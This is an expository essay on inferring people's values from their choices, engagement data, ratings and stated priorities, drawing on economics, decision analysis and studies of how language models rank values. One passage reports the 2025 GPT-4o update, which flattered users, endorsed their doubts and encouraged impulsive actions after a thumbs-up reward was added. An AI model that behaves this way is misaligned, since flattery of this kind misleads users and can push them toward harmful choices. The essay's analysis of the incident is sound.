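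Economists developed revealed preference theory to study choices without making claims about anyone's mind. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that the theory's consistency condition makes sense only if choices express an underlying preference. If "prefers" just means "chooses", there is no reason why someone who chose the park over the main road on Monday should not choose the main road on Tuesday. Sen added that people often follow social rules instead of their own preferences. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

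The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs, because any choice fits any preference given suitable beliefs. The poker player Alice, for example, could call in order to win or in order to lose. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that economics must avoid mentioning mental states.

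In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues against a recent revival of the view that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. Besides the argument from belief, Beck discusses one from causality. If the commuter's preference for the park is only a pattern in her trips, it cannot cause them.

Three cases show how far these criticisms apply. In the first, a man drinks a glass of poison because he believes it is water. An observer who ignored his belief would conclude that he likes poison. Hausman's remedy works here because the man's choice and belief together show that he wanted water. A defender of revealed preference could reply that he chose "a drink he took for water", but describing his choice that way requires knowing what he believed.

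The dinner guest who leaves the last apple, but would take it if there were an orange beside it, has no false beliefs. The consistency condition implies that she prefers nothing to an apple and an apple to nothing. She is not confused, as Sen's criticism explains. She likes apples but does not want to take the last piece of fruit, and the contradiction disappears if an observer treats "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple" as different options. However, the observer could remove any inconsistency this way, for example by treating the park on Monday and the park on Tuesday as different options. The observer needs to know something about her reasons to decide which differences matter.

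The addict who wants to stop is the hardest case. He knows what the drug is and what it does to him, and his choices are consistent because he takes it every day. An observer who also took his beliefs into account would be even more confident that he prefers the drug. Sen argues that the observer should consider a person's objectives, but the addict has two conflicting ones, to satisfy the craving and to be free of it.

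Some economists would exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Full-Stack Alignment* that deciding which conditions to exclude requires a judgement about what is good for people, which cannot come from the choices. This judgement is a practical example of the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is needed whenever values are inferred from behaviour.

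### When more observation would help

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour the inversion problem. In its example, a smart pantry records that a user always eats Doritos when they are available and infers that he prefers them, though he may want to eat better and eat them only because they are there. If the pantry keeps stocking them, he will keep eating them, which will seem to confirm the mistaken inference.

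The table considers six causes of the problem and asks whether the assistant could overcome each by recording more of the commuter's trips.

| Why behaviour misleads | Example | Would a longer record help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thinks the park gate is locked until nine | Only if she discovers the truth | Telling her the opening time |
| Habit | She takes the main road because she always has | Only if something interrupts the habit | Comparing her trips before and after a road closure |
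| Lack of self-control | She takes the road past a bakery and buys pastries she had resolved not to buy | No, it makes the temptation look like a firm preference | Looking at choices she makes in advance |
| Missing options | She would love a riverside path, but there is none | No | Asking about the path, or building it |
| A social rule that depends on what is on offer | She leaves the last shared bicycle for someone else | Yes, if the number of bicycles varies | Recording how many were left |
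| Knowing that she is watched | She avoids a street with a betting shop because her employer can see her trips | No, if she always knows | Letting her keep trips private |

Interrupting a habit does not by itself show what someone preferred beforehand. If the commuter keeps using the park after the main road reopens, she may have preferred it all along, or she may have discovered during the closure how pleasant it is. Fatigue raises a similar question. The Stanford chapter cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed during the day as they tired. A longer record can reveal such a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the morning prescriptions better reflect the doctors' judgement.

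The options on offer can also change what a person believes. Suppose the city adds a route through the park with a police escort. The commuter used to prefer the park to the main road, but she may now infer that the park is dangerous. She has no interest in the escort, so she may take the main road instead. The Boltzmann-rational formula cannot represent this reversal.

People may stop wanting options they don't have. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, a comment published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, contrasts Sen's concern that people under oppressive conditions lower their expectations with the traditional liberal view that choices are a reasonable guide to what people value. Sen's concern is hard to test by observing behaviour, because contented people and resigned people can make the same choices.

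An observer who knows what someone is trying to achieve may still be unable to tell what they believe. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this for AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, an observer knows a medical AI's goal and has unlimited records of its two treatments and their results. The records fit two models of the disease, and the AI may believe either. For new patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed, one model implies success rates of 80% for treatment A and 20% for treatment B, while the other implies 40% and 80%. The observer therefore cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients. The proof assumes an agent that always picks the option it believes is best. People often don't, so they should be even harder to predict.

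### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media platforms can compare behaviour with stated wishes on a large scale. Twitter ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, for instance by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

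In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). They left readers angrier and with a worse opinion of the other side, but also slightly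 happier.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So what people say they want to see can also be a poor guide to their values, if those values include fairness to opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell greatly without people being shown more from their own side.

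The third timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might get different results. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. More importantly, the study compared people's answers with the algorithm's selections rather than with those people's own clicks and replies. Some of the gap may therefore come from the algorithm's errors in predicting engagement.

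A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), recorded what 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) did, after recruiting them in September and October 2024. Participants stated their own values, and a language model labelled which of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, each post expressed. The researchers measured agreement between rankings of the values on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

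People's stated values agreed with the posts from accounts they had chosen to follow (0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values they cared less about (−0.15). Among people's own actions, reposts agreed most with their stated values (0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans), followed by likes (0.25 and 0.22), while replies showed almost no agreement (−0.07 and 0.06).

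Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an algorithm of this kind could show users more to argue with each time they argue. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of actions were replies. If that share holds for the labelled actions, the result for replies is based on about 65 of them. A replication again found that the algorithm promoted posts at odds with Democrats' values, but the posts it promoted to Republicans agreed slightly with their values.

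### Using a service more and valuing it less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform can harm its users by relying on their behaviour to judge what they want, even if its only goal is to make them happy. They compare the platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will put the bowl out of reach.

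In their model, a user looks at a series of items, such as short videos. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability q. With probability p, an item also triggers an impulse to go straight on to the next one, whether or not she is still interested. The averages per session are

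items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is interested. The second covers the time when she stays only on impulse, losing W on every item and gaining nothing. The table shows four services with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Service | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
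| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more tempting | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish the last two services, although one is worthless to the user and the other is worth twice as much as the original. The user in the model also knows what a visit is worth to her on average, so she will stop visiting if the platform makes its items any more tempting than in the third row. As the items became more tempting, use would rise steadily and then drop to zero.

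Temptation is not always harmful, because tempting items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. The user is best off at p = 0.5, where a session is worth 6 to her. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.9, where their value to her is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could reveal whether people value the time they spend on a platform or stay on impulse. The platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. It could count how many people visit, since a service that gets longer sessions from fewer visitors is probably becoming more tempting and less valuable. It could also insert a break, because someone who leaves as soon as an impulse is interrupted was probably no longer interested.

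The model is theoretical and does not estimate how much online activity is impulsive. It also assumes that the user's reflective preferences are her real ones. Most people would accept that assumption in the potato chip example, but it is the same kind of judgement that the addict example required.

### Thumbs up

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer falls between behaviour, such as a click, and a considered reply to a survey. People give it while using the service, but it also expresses an opinion.

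In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one of several changes in the update was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, the company said, and had probably amplified the problem.

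OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how they used the product, and the results seemed good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

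Pairwise comparisons were thus among the signals that did not stop the release, probably because they, like the ratings, recorded what people thought of an answer when they read it. If the commuter announces after a bad morning that she will quit her job, she may well give a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls this brave, but she might judge the answer differently a month later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account reports a test of the thumbs data alone, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

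### The case for behaviour

Economists have good reasons to trust behaviour more than answers to questions. Milli and colleagues note that people's answers may not predict what they do, and that people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Walking through the park also adds four minutes to the commuter's trip, so she has to weigh the trees against the time, which she doesn't have to do when she answers a question. Nor is her choice of route prompted by a leading question such as "Do you care about nature?"

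The same doubts apply to the Twitter study. Participants gave up nothing by saying they did not want to see an angry tweet, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy such tweets. Behaviour avoids this problem only if people don't know or don't care that someone is recording it.

The results from X also suggest that some behaviour represents people's values fairly well. Follows and reposts agreed with people's stated values much better than replies did, although the small number of replies makes this comparison uncertain. How deliberately someone acts may therefore matter more than whether a system observes their behaviour or asks them what they value.

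Platforms can also use both kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that including survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. If so, what people say they want can help predict their behaviour beyond a single session.

Behaviour can reveal that people distrust their own impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform should take note if more users choose to add breaks to their feeds as it optimises for engagement. Similarly, an addict who pays for a place in a clinic shows that he wants to stop, but a system that records only how often he takes the drug will miss this.

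## Why asking "which value matters more?" can give meaningless answers

Instead of watching the commuter's trips or showing her routes, the assistant could ask her whether time or scenery matters more to her. She would probably answer without hesitation, and her answer would seem to reflect her values directly, unaffected by habit, temptation or badly drawn maps.

Each route on the screen has a definite travel time and a definite stretch of trees, so her choice ranks one combination above another. But asking her whether time or scenery matters more doesn't specify how many minutes or how many trees. Her answer can still guide the assistant if each value has a fixed weight for her and the assistant knows what amounts she had in mind, but often at least one of these conditions fails.

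### When a value has a single weight

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that serve several aims, usually score options with an additive model:

v(a) = k₁v₁(a) + k₂v₂(a) + … + kₙvₙ(a).

Here vᵢ(a) measures how well option a does on value i, often on a scale from 0 for the worst available option to 100 for the best. The weight kᵢ determines how much value i counts, and the weights add up to 1. In this model, "time matters more than scenery" means that time has the larger weight.

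Each value has a single weight only if its contribution to the total does not depend on the levels of the other values. Suppose the commuter also cares about safety. On a path where she feels safe, trees add 3.1 to her score. On a path where she feels unsafe, she watches the people around her and doesn't notice the trees, so they add nothing. So the importance of scenery is either 3.1 or 0, depending on the path.

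If half the paths in the assistant's data are safe, an additive model might give trees the average value, 1.55. If a minute is worth 0.5, the assistant would then advise her against a safe path with trees that takes four minutes longer, even though she would prefer that path. If both paths were unsafe, it would send her two minutes out of her way for trees she would not look at. Moral values can interact in the same way. If praise comforts a friend only when he believes it is honest, we can't say how much its kindness matters without knowing how honest it is.

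An analyst can add a term for the interaction. With s = 1 for a path with trees, t = 1 for a safe path and 0 otherwise for each, the score becomes

v = k × t + 3.1 × s × t,

where k is now the value of safety on a path without trees. This formula describes her preferences correctly, but the weight on scenery is now 3.1 × t, which changes with safety. "How much does scenery matter?" then has no single answer.

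The additive model is more plausible when the options are similar. The commuter's taste for trees may well be constant across the three safe routes she considers each morning, even if it would vary across all the paths in the city. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, mentions this as one argument for fitting the scales to the options being considered.

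### The missing amounts

Even if the commuter's values do not interact, "which value matters more?" doesn't specify how much of each is gained or lost. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

Whether time or scenery matters more to the commuter has no answer until someone specifies how much of each is at stake. On the earlier estimates, each extra minute of travel lowers a route's value to her by 0.5, and the park raises it by 3.1. If the park route takes 4 minutes longer, the extra time lowers its value by 2.0, so scenery matters more. At 10 minutes the reduction is 5.0, so time matters more, even though her values haven't changed. If half as much park is worth half as much to her, it adds only 1.55, and time matters more even at 4 minutes.

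Asking for the weights themselves does not help, because a weight depends on the units. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver with two routes. A short trip through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, measured by travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, measured by fuel. A motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

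city centre: 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4.

The driver takes the motorway, although the value with the larger weight favours the city centre. If we measure time in units half as long, the efficiency scores double to −3.6 and −4.2, and equal weights give the same totals as before. The same driver can therefore be described as caring twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, or equally about both, depending on the unit of time.

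Scaling every value from 0 to 100 removes the units but makes the weights depend on the range of options. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) describes an apartment hunter who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the $20 covers 10 points of the rent scale and the 10 miles cover 50 points of the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the only apartments left are between 5 and 15 miles from work, the same 10 miles cover all 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight.

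In general, if the range of one value becomes T times as large in terms of what it is worth to the person, its weight k should become

new k = T × k / (T × k + 1 − k).

When the commuter's routes differ by up to 4 minutes, the weight on time is 2.0 / (2.0 + 3.1) = 0.39. If a detour increases the difference to 10 minutes, the range is 2.5 times as wide, and the weight should rise to 5.0 / (5.0 + 3.1) = 0.62. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states the general requirement: weights must be proportional to what one unit on each scale is worth. Otherwise they do not reflect the trade-offs people are willing to make.

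### Whether people supply the amounts themselves

People who rate the importance of a value may silently take the range of options into account. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with 24 psychology students, four of whom could not follow the instructions. The others weighted six features of apartments and of sites for gas plants. The researchers then changed the range of one feature, for example by making 15 break-ins a year the worst case instead of 20, and the students weighted the features again. They did not adjust their weights appropriately, even though the instructions told them to consider the ranges.

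A change from 20 break-ins to 15 is easy to overlook, so in a second experiment the researchers used a choice between cars with only two features. They asked students directly whether the weights should change when the range of one feature doubled, and most said no.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking in two experiments. The table adapts them to the commuter. The last column gives the sensitivities that Monat reports from Fischer's work, on a scale where 0 means people ignored the range and 1 means they adjusted their weights as the theory requires.

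| Method | What the assistant would ask | Sensitivity to range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How important are time and scenery to you? | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | Your route takes 30 minutes and has no trees. Would you rather cut it to 20 minutes or add the park, and how much is the other change worth by comparison? | 0.62 |
| Trade-off | How many extra minutes would you accept in exchange for the park? | 0.63 to 0.78 |

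Swing weighting fixes the question by specifying the amounts being compared. The person imagines an option that is as bad as possible on everything and picks the one improvement, or "swing", from worst to best that she would most like. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. On the commuter's estimates, cutting 10 minutes is worth 5.0 and gets 100 points, while the park gets 62. The question about values has in effect become a comparison between a 20-minute route without trees and a 30-minute route with them. If the assistant instead offered to cut only 4 minutes, the park would get 100 points and the time 65.

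The repair is incomplete, because people still adjusted less than they should have. Fischer found that trade-off questions had their own bias, giving the most important feature more weight than the other two methods did. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) also found that people adjusted too little with both methods tested.

Fischer proposed that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare differences on one feature with differences on another. A later experiment, reported in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, supports this. One method it tested was the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from judgements of how much more important one feature is than another. Participants had already seen the ranges, because they evaluated the options before weighting the features, but the weights from this method were still significantly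 less sensitive to range than those from swing or trade-off questions. Familiarity with the options is apparently not enough to make people account for the range if the question mentions only the names of the features.

These errors can change a decision. In an example that Monat adapted from earlier textbooks, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cheapest car costs $15,900 and is the worst, or joint worst, on the other three criteria. The car that is best on those three costs $16,100. On scales from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets 10 for price and 0 for the rest, totalling 7.0. The other car gets 0 for price and 10 for the rest, totalling 3.0, so a $200 saving outweighs all the other differences.

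With fully adjusted weights, the best car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But with the weights Monat calculates for a sensitivity of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat designed the example so that the most heavily weighted feature barely varies, and acknowledges that insufficient adjustment does not change the outcome of many decisions.

Monat concludes from these experiments, unusually, that if people are reluctant to change their importance weights, analysts should leave the weights alone and change the scales. Each scale should run from the worst to the best that the person can imagine or has experienced, not from the worst to the best option on offer. For example, a buyer might consider $6,000 the worst price for a television and $4,000 the best. If the only two sets on offer cost $5,050 and $5,200, they score 4.75 and 4.0 out of 10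 on this scale, whereas a scale fitted to the options would give them 10 and 0.

Monat describes a set of experiments that supports the idea that people rate importance relative to a range they already have in mind. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to the range presented in five of their six experiments. The other experiment used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. The range presented had a substantial effect there because participants had no range of their own to use.

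This suggests that the commuter's answer, "scenery", is not random, since she may be thinking of a typical detour of a few minutes. But the assistant does not know which detour she has in mind, and she may not know either. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on ranges supplied by the researchers. Monat's method also requires the person to name the ends of each scale, so it does not make a question that mentions no amounts meaningful.

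### The same word, different values

Supplying the amounts does not help if the person and the assistant understand the value differently. Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot to interview people about what they pay attention to when they make a choice, and found that "honesty" can stand for several distinct values. These include qualifying a claim to match the evidence, noticing how the listener might misunderstand and inviting her to give her own view, and saying what feels true to oneself even when that is hard. Someone who ranks kindness above honesty might be thinking only of the last, which seems the most likely to hurt someone.

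Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Two flatmates could both put fairness first and still disagree about who should clean the kitchen.

Some values in a questionnaire may be unfamiliar to respondents, and a forced choice between two values gives a respondent no way to say that one of the words means little to her. The questionnaire may also lack values that matter locally. For a survey of 205 Sri Lankans, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, checked whether questions from international surveys made sense in Sri Lanka and added values that those surveys did not cover well.

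A value's priority can depend on the situation even if everyone agrees on what the value means. A driver might generally put efficiency first but put sustainability first in densely populated areas, where more people breathe the fumes. If she is asked which matters more "in general", she has to average over situations, and the assistant does not know which ones she included or how often it will encounter them. The question therefore needs to specify the situation as well as the amounts.

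### Language models that rank values

Researchers have recently asked language models this kind of question. Their studies show how much a ranking of values can depend on the method that produced it. Because the studies did not test people, they cannot show whether people's stated priorities match their choices.

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between every pair of values. The 1,200 questions used five wordings, such as which value is more important to uphold and which should take precedence. The answers gave each model's stated ranking.

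To infer a second ranking from choices, the researchers gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another has manipulated its test results, but exposing this would halt promising trials for dying patients. Another language model had labelled the values that supported each action. Whenever a model chose an action, the values supporting it gained rating points from those supporting the alternative, as a chess winner gains points from the loser.

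Privacy came 14th out of 16 values in the stated rankings of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but first in the rankings inferred from their choices. The correlation between the stated and inferred rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). With only 16 values, chance could plausibly produce any correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the two rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

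Vague words do not seem to explain the mismatch. When Chiu and colleagues added a definition of each value to the questions, the stated rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.976 and 0.991 between the old and new rankings. Wording still mattered, since each model's stated priorities varied more across the five wordings than its inferred priorities did across five settings, such as healthcare and education. They conclude that choices are the more reliable evidence.

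The ranking inferred from choices also leaves out how much of each value was at stake. Each dilemma pits a breach of privacy against a loss of something else, and the language model that generated the dilemmas set how serious each would be. If it tended to produce grave breaches of privacy and minor lapses in creativity, privacy would rank high for any model whose choices sensibly reflected the stakes, and a different set of dilemmas could produce a different order.

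The inferred priorities also changed with who was affected, which a single list of priorities does not show. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when it concerned humans than when it concerned other AI systems, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and varied the available answers. In the original version, models had to pick one value or action, while in the new version they could also answer that they preferred both equally or that it depends. They gave one of these new answers to 48 to 100% of the questions about named values. Many equal or "it depends" preferences had therefore appeared in the forced-choice rankings as firm priorities.

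When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers only in the questions about named values, the ranking from those questions correlated more strongly with the ranking from forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. They left neutral answers out of both rankings, and some models gave so many that few choices remained for ranking the values. The same model can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers it is allowed to give.

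Mahajan and colleagues also included a model's own stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models it moved them further away. Instructions may be a weak way to change a model's behaviour. But a ranked list of 16 words is also poor guidance, because it doesn't specify how serious a breach of privacy a model should accept to prevent a given harm.

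### Learning the weights without asking for them

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn what each value means in a given setting and then infer from a person's behaviour how heavily that person weights it, without asking anyone which value matters more.

In the first stage, people compare two courses of behaviour by a single value, for example by how much more sustainable one trip is than another. The answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well each trip serves the value. It follows the Bradley–Terry formula but measures how much the trips differ, not the probability of a choice. An answer of 0.5 means that the trips are equally sustainable, and an answer near 1 means that the first is far more sustainable. The method needs these degrees because it later adds the values together, and a ranking alone would not be enough to tell whether a large gain in one value makes up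 for a small loss in another. If exact degrees are unavailable, people can rate each trip on a fixed scale instead.

The second stage uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer the weights from a person's trips. Each weight now refers to a scale the system has already learned, so the amounts are no longer missing.

In a simulated fire, the method estimated, to within 0.002, the weights that firefighters gave to professional practice and to saving as many people as possible. The learned model's rankings also matched the simulated firefighters' true preferences on more than 99% of randomly chosen pairs of action sequences.

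The other test used 714 road segments from Shanghai's road network and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method predicted the simulated drivers' routes almost perfectly but sometimes got the drivers' weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These wrongly imply that the driver cares about sustainability and values comfort almost as much as efficiency.

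The mistake happens because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can explain the same trips. Even with the wrong weights, the model correctly predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of trips. So it is good enough to plan routes on these roads, but not to show which value matters more to the driver.

Both tests used simulated agents, not people. The agents acted on weighted sums of the values, as the method assumes, and the researchers gave the system the agents' complete policies rather than a limited record of trips. The method also assumes that everyone in a society understands each value in roughly the same way and that people decide mainly by their values. The additive model's condition also applies, so the method could not represent a commuter who enjoys trees only where she feels safe. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning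 separate weights for different situations but have not yet done so.

### Asking which value is wiser here

Klingefjord and colleagues still ask people to compare two values directly, but they ask which is wiser in a particular context instead of which matters more. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what was really important about the other, or balance it against further concerns.

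Suppose the commuter used to choose her route by scenery alone and was often late. She now takes the park route whenever it adds no more than about six minutes. On this definition, the new rule could count as wiser for her commute because it preserves what she cared about and also accounts for time. It also specifies how much extra time she will accept for the scenery, which the question "time or scenery?" leaves out.

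The researchers tried this with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its reply. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about real choices in which that concern had mattered. It then summarised the person's value on a card, which they could edit.

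For pairs of related values, GPT-4 next wrote short stories about someone who shifts from basing choices on one value to basing them on the other. Participants read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

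The researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, to find the leading value for a context. A value ranks higher if arrows lead to it from other high-ranking values. The value that came up most often in interviews with women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, although nobody had marked these women as experts. It fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes.

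Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt the process had represented them well. When shown their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. People therefore accepted the procedure, which matters if a company wants to justify how its chatbot behaves. But their acceptance doesn't show that the values at the top are wiser, or that the same people would draw the same arrows again.

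The stories are the weakest part of the design. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. A fairer test would also show participants a story with the reverse change. If they approved of both, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the participants' judgement.

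It is also unclear how closely the values fit their contexts. Participants saw a mix of cards and approved of 38.2% of those that others had written for the same request and 38.3% of those written for the other two requests. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card written about homework suits a question about abortion equally well, it may be too general to settle what the chatbot should do in either case.

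The study included only Americans and covered only three requests, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. They also point out that a value can be wise for a person but unsuitable for a chatbot in the same situation, for example when someone needs a therapist. Participants were asked in interviews what the chatbot should consider, but they drew their answers from choices in their own lives.

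## Values that cannot be put in order

A person may have no ranking to give, even when the question specifies the amounts, the situation and what each value means. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this because it gives every option a score, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher than the other.

Suppose the commuter is thinking of changing careers and asks the assistant whether she should become a lawyer or a philosopher. She has talked to people in both professions and thought about it for months, but she still can't say which career would be better.

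### Five ways to have no answer

| Situation | How the options relate | Example | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | They are equally good | Two identical seats on a train | Any small improvement to one of them |
| Ignorance | One may be better, but the person does not know which | Two dishes she has never tasted | Tasting them |
| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to give an answer | Whether a man with thin hair all over is balder than a man with a bald patch | A more precise definition |
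| Incomparability | Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds | A student torn between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother | Nothing about the options themselves |
| Parity | Neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are still comparable | The creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo | A commitment to one of them |

The student is Jean-Paul Sartre's example. Parity is the proposal of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Philosophers who recognise only three relations would call things that are on a par incomparable, and some deny that either of the last two situations ever occurs.

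Chang's case for parity starts with a series of imaginary sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must also be comparable to Michelangelo. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning about removing one hair at a time seems to show that a man with no hair is not bald.

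### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that two options can be neither ranked nor equal has four premises. In Chang's example, they are:

1. Neither the legal career nor the philosophical career is better.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is still not better than the philosophical career.
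4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.

If the two original careers were equally good, the second and fourth premises would imply that the better-paid legal career is better than the philosophical one. This contradicts the third premise, so the original careers are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, by the first premise.

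Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the same judgements also support rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The fourth premise follows from transitivity, so someone sure of completeness, the principle that for any two options either one is better or they are equal, can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Raleigh mentions an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases.

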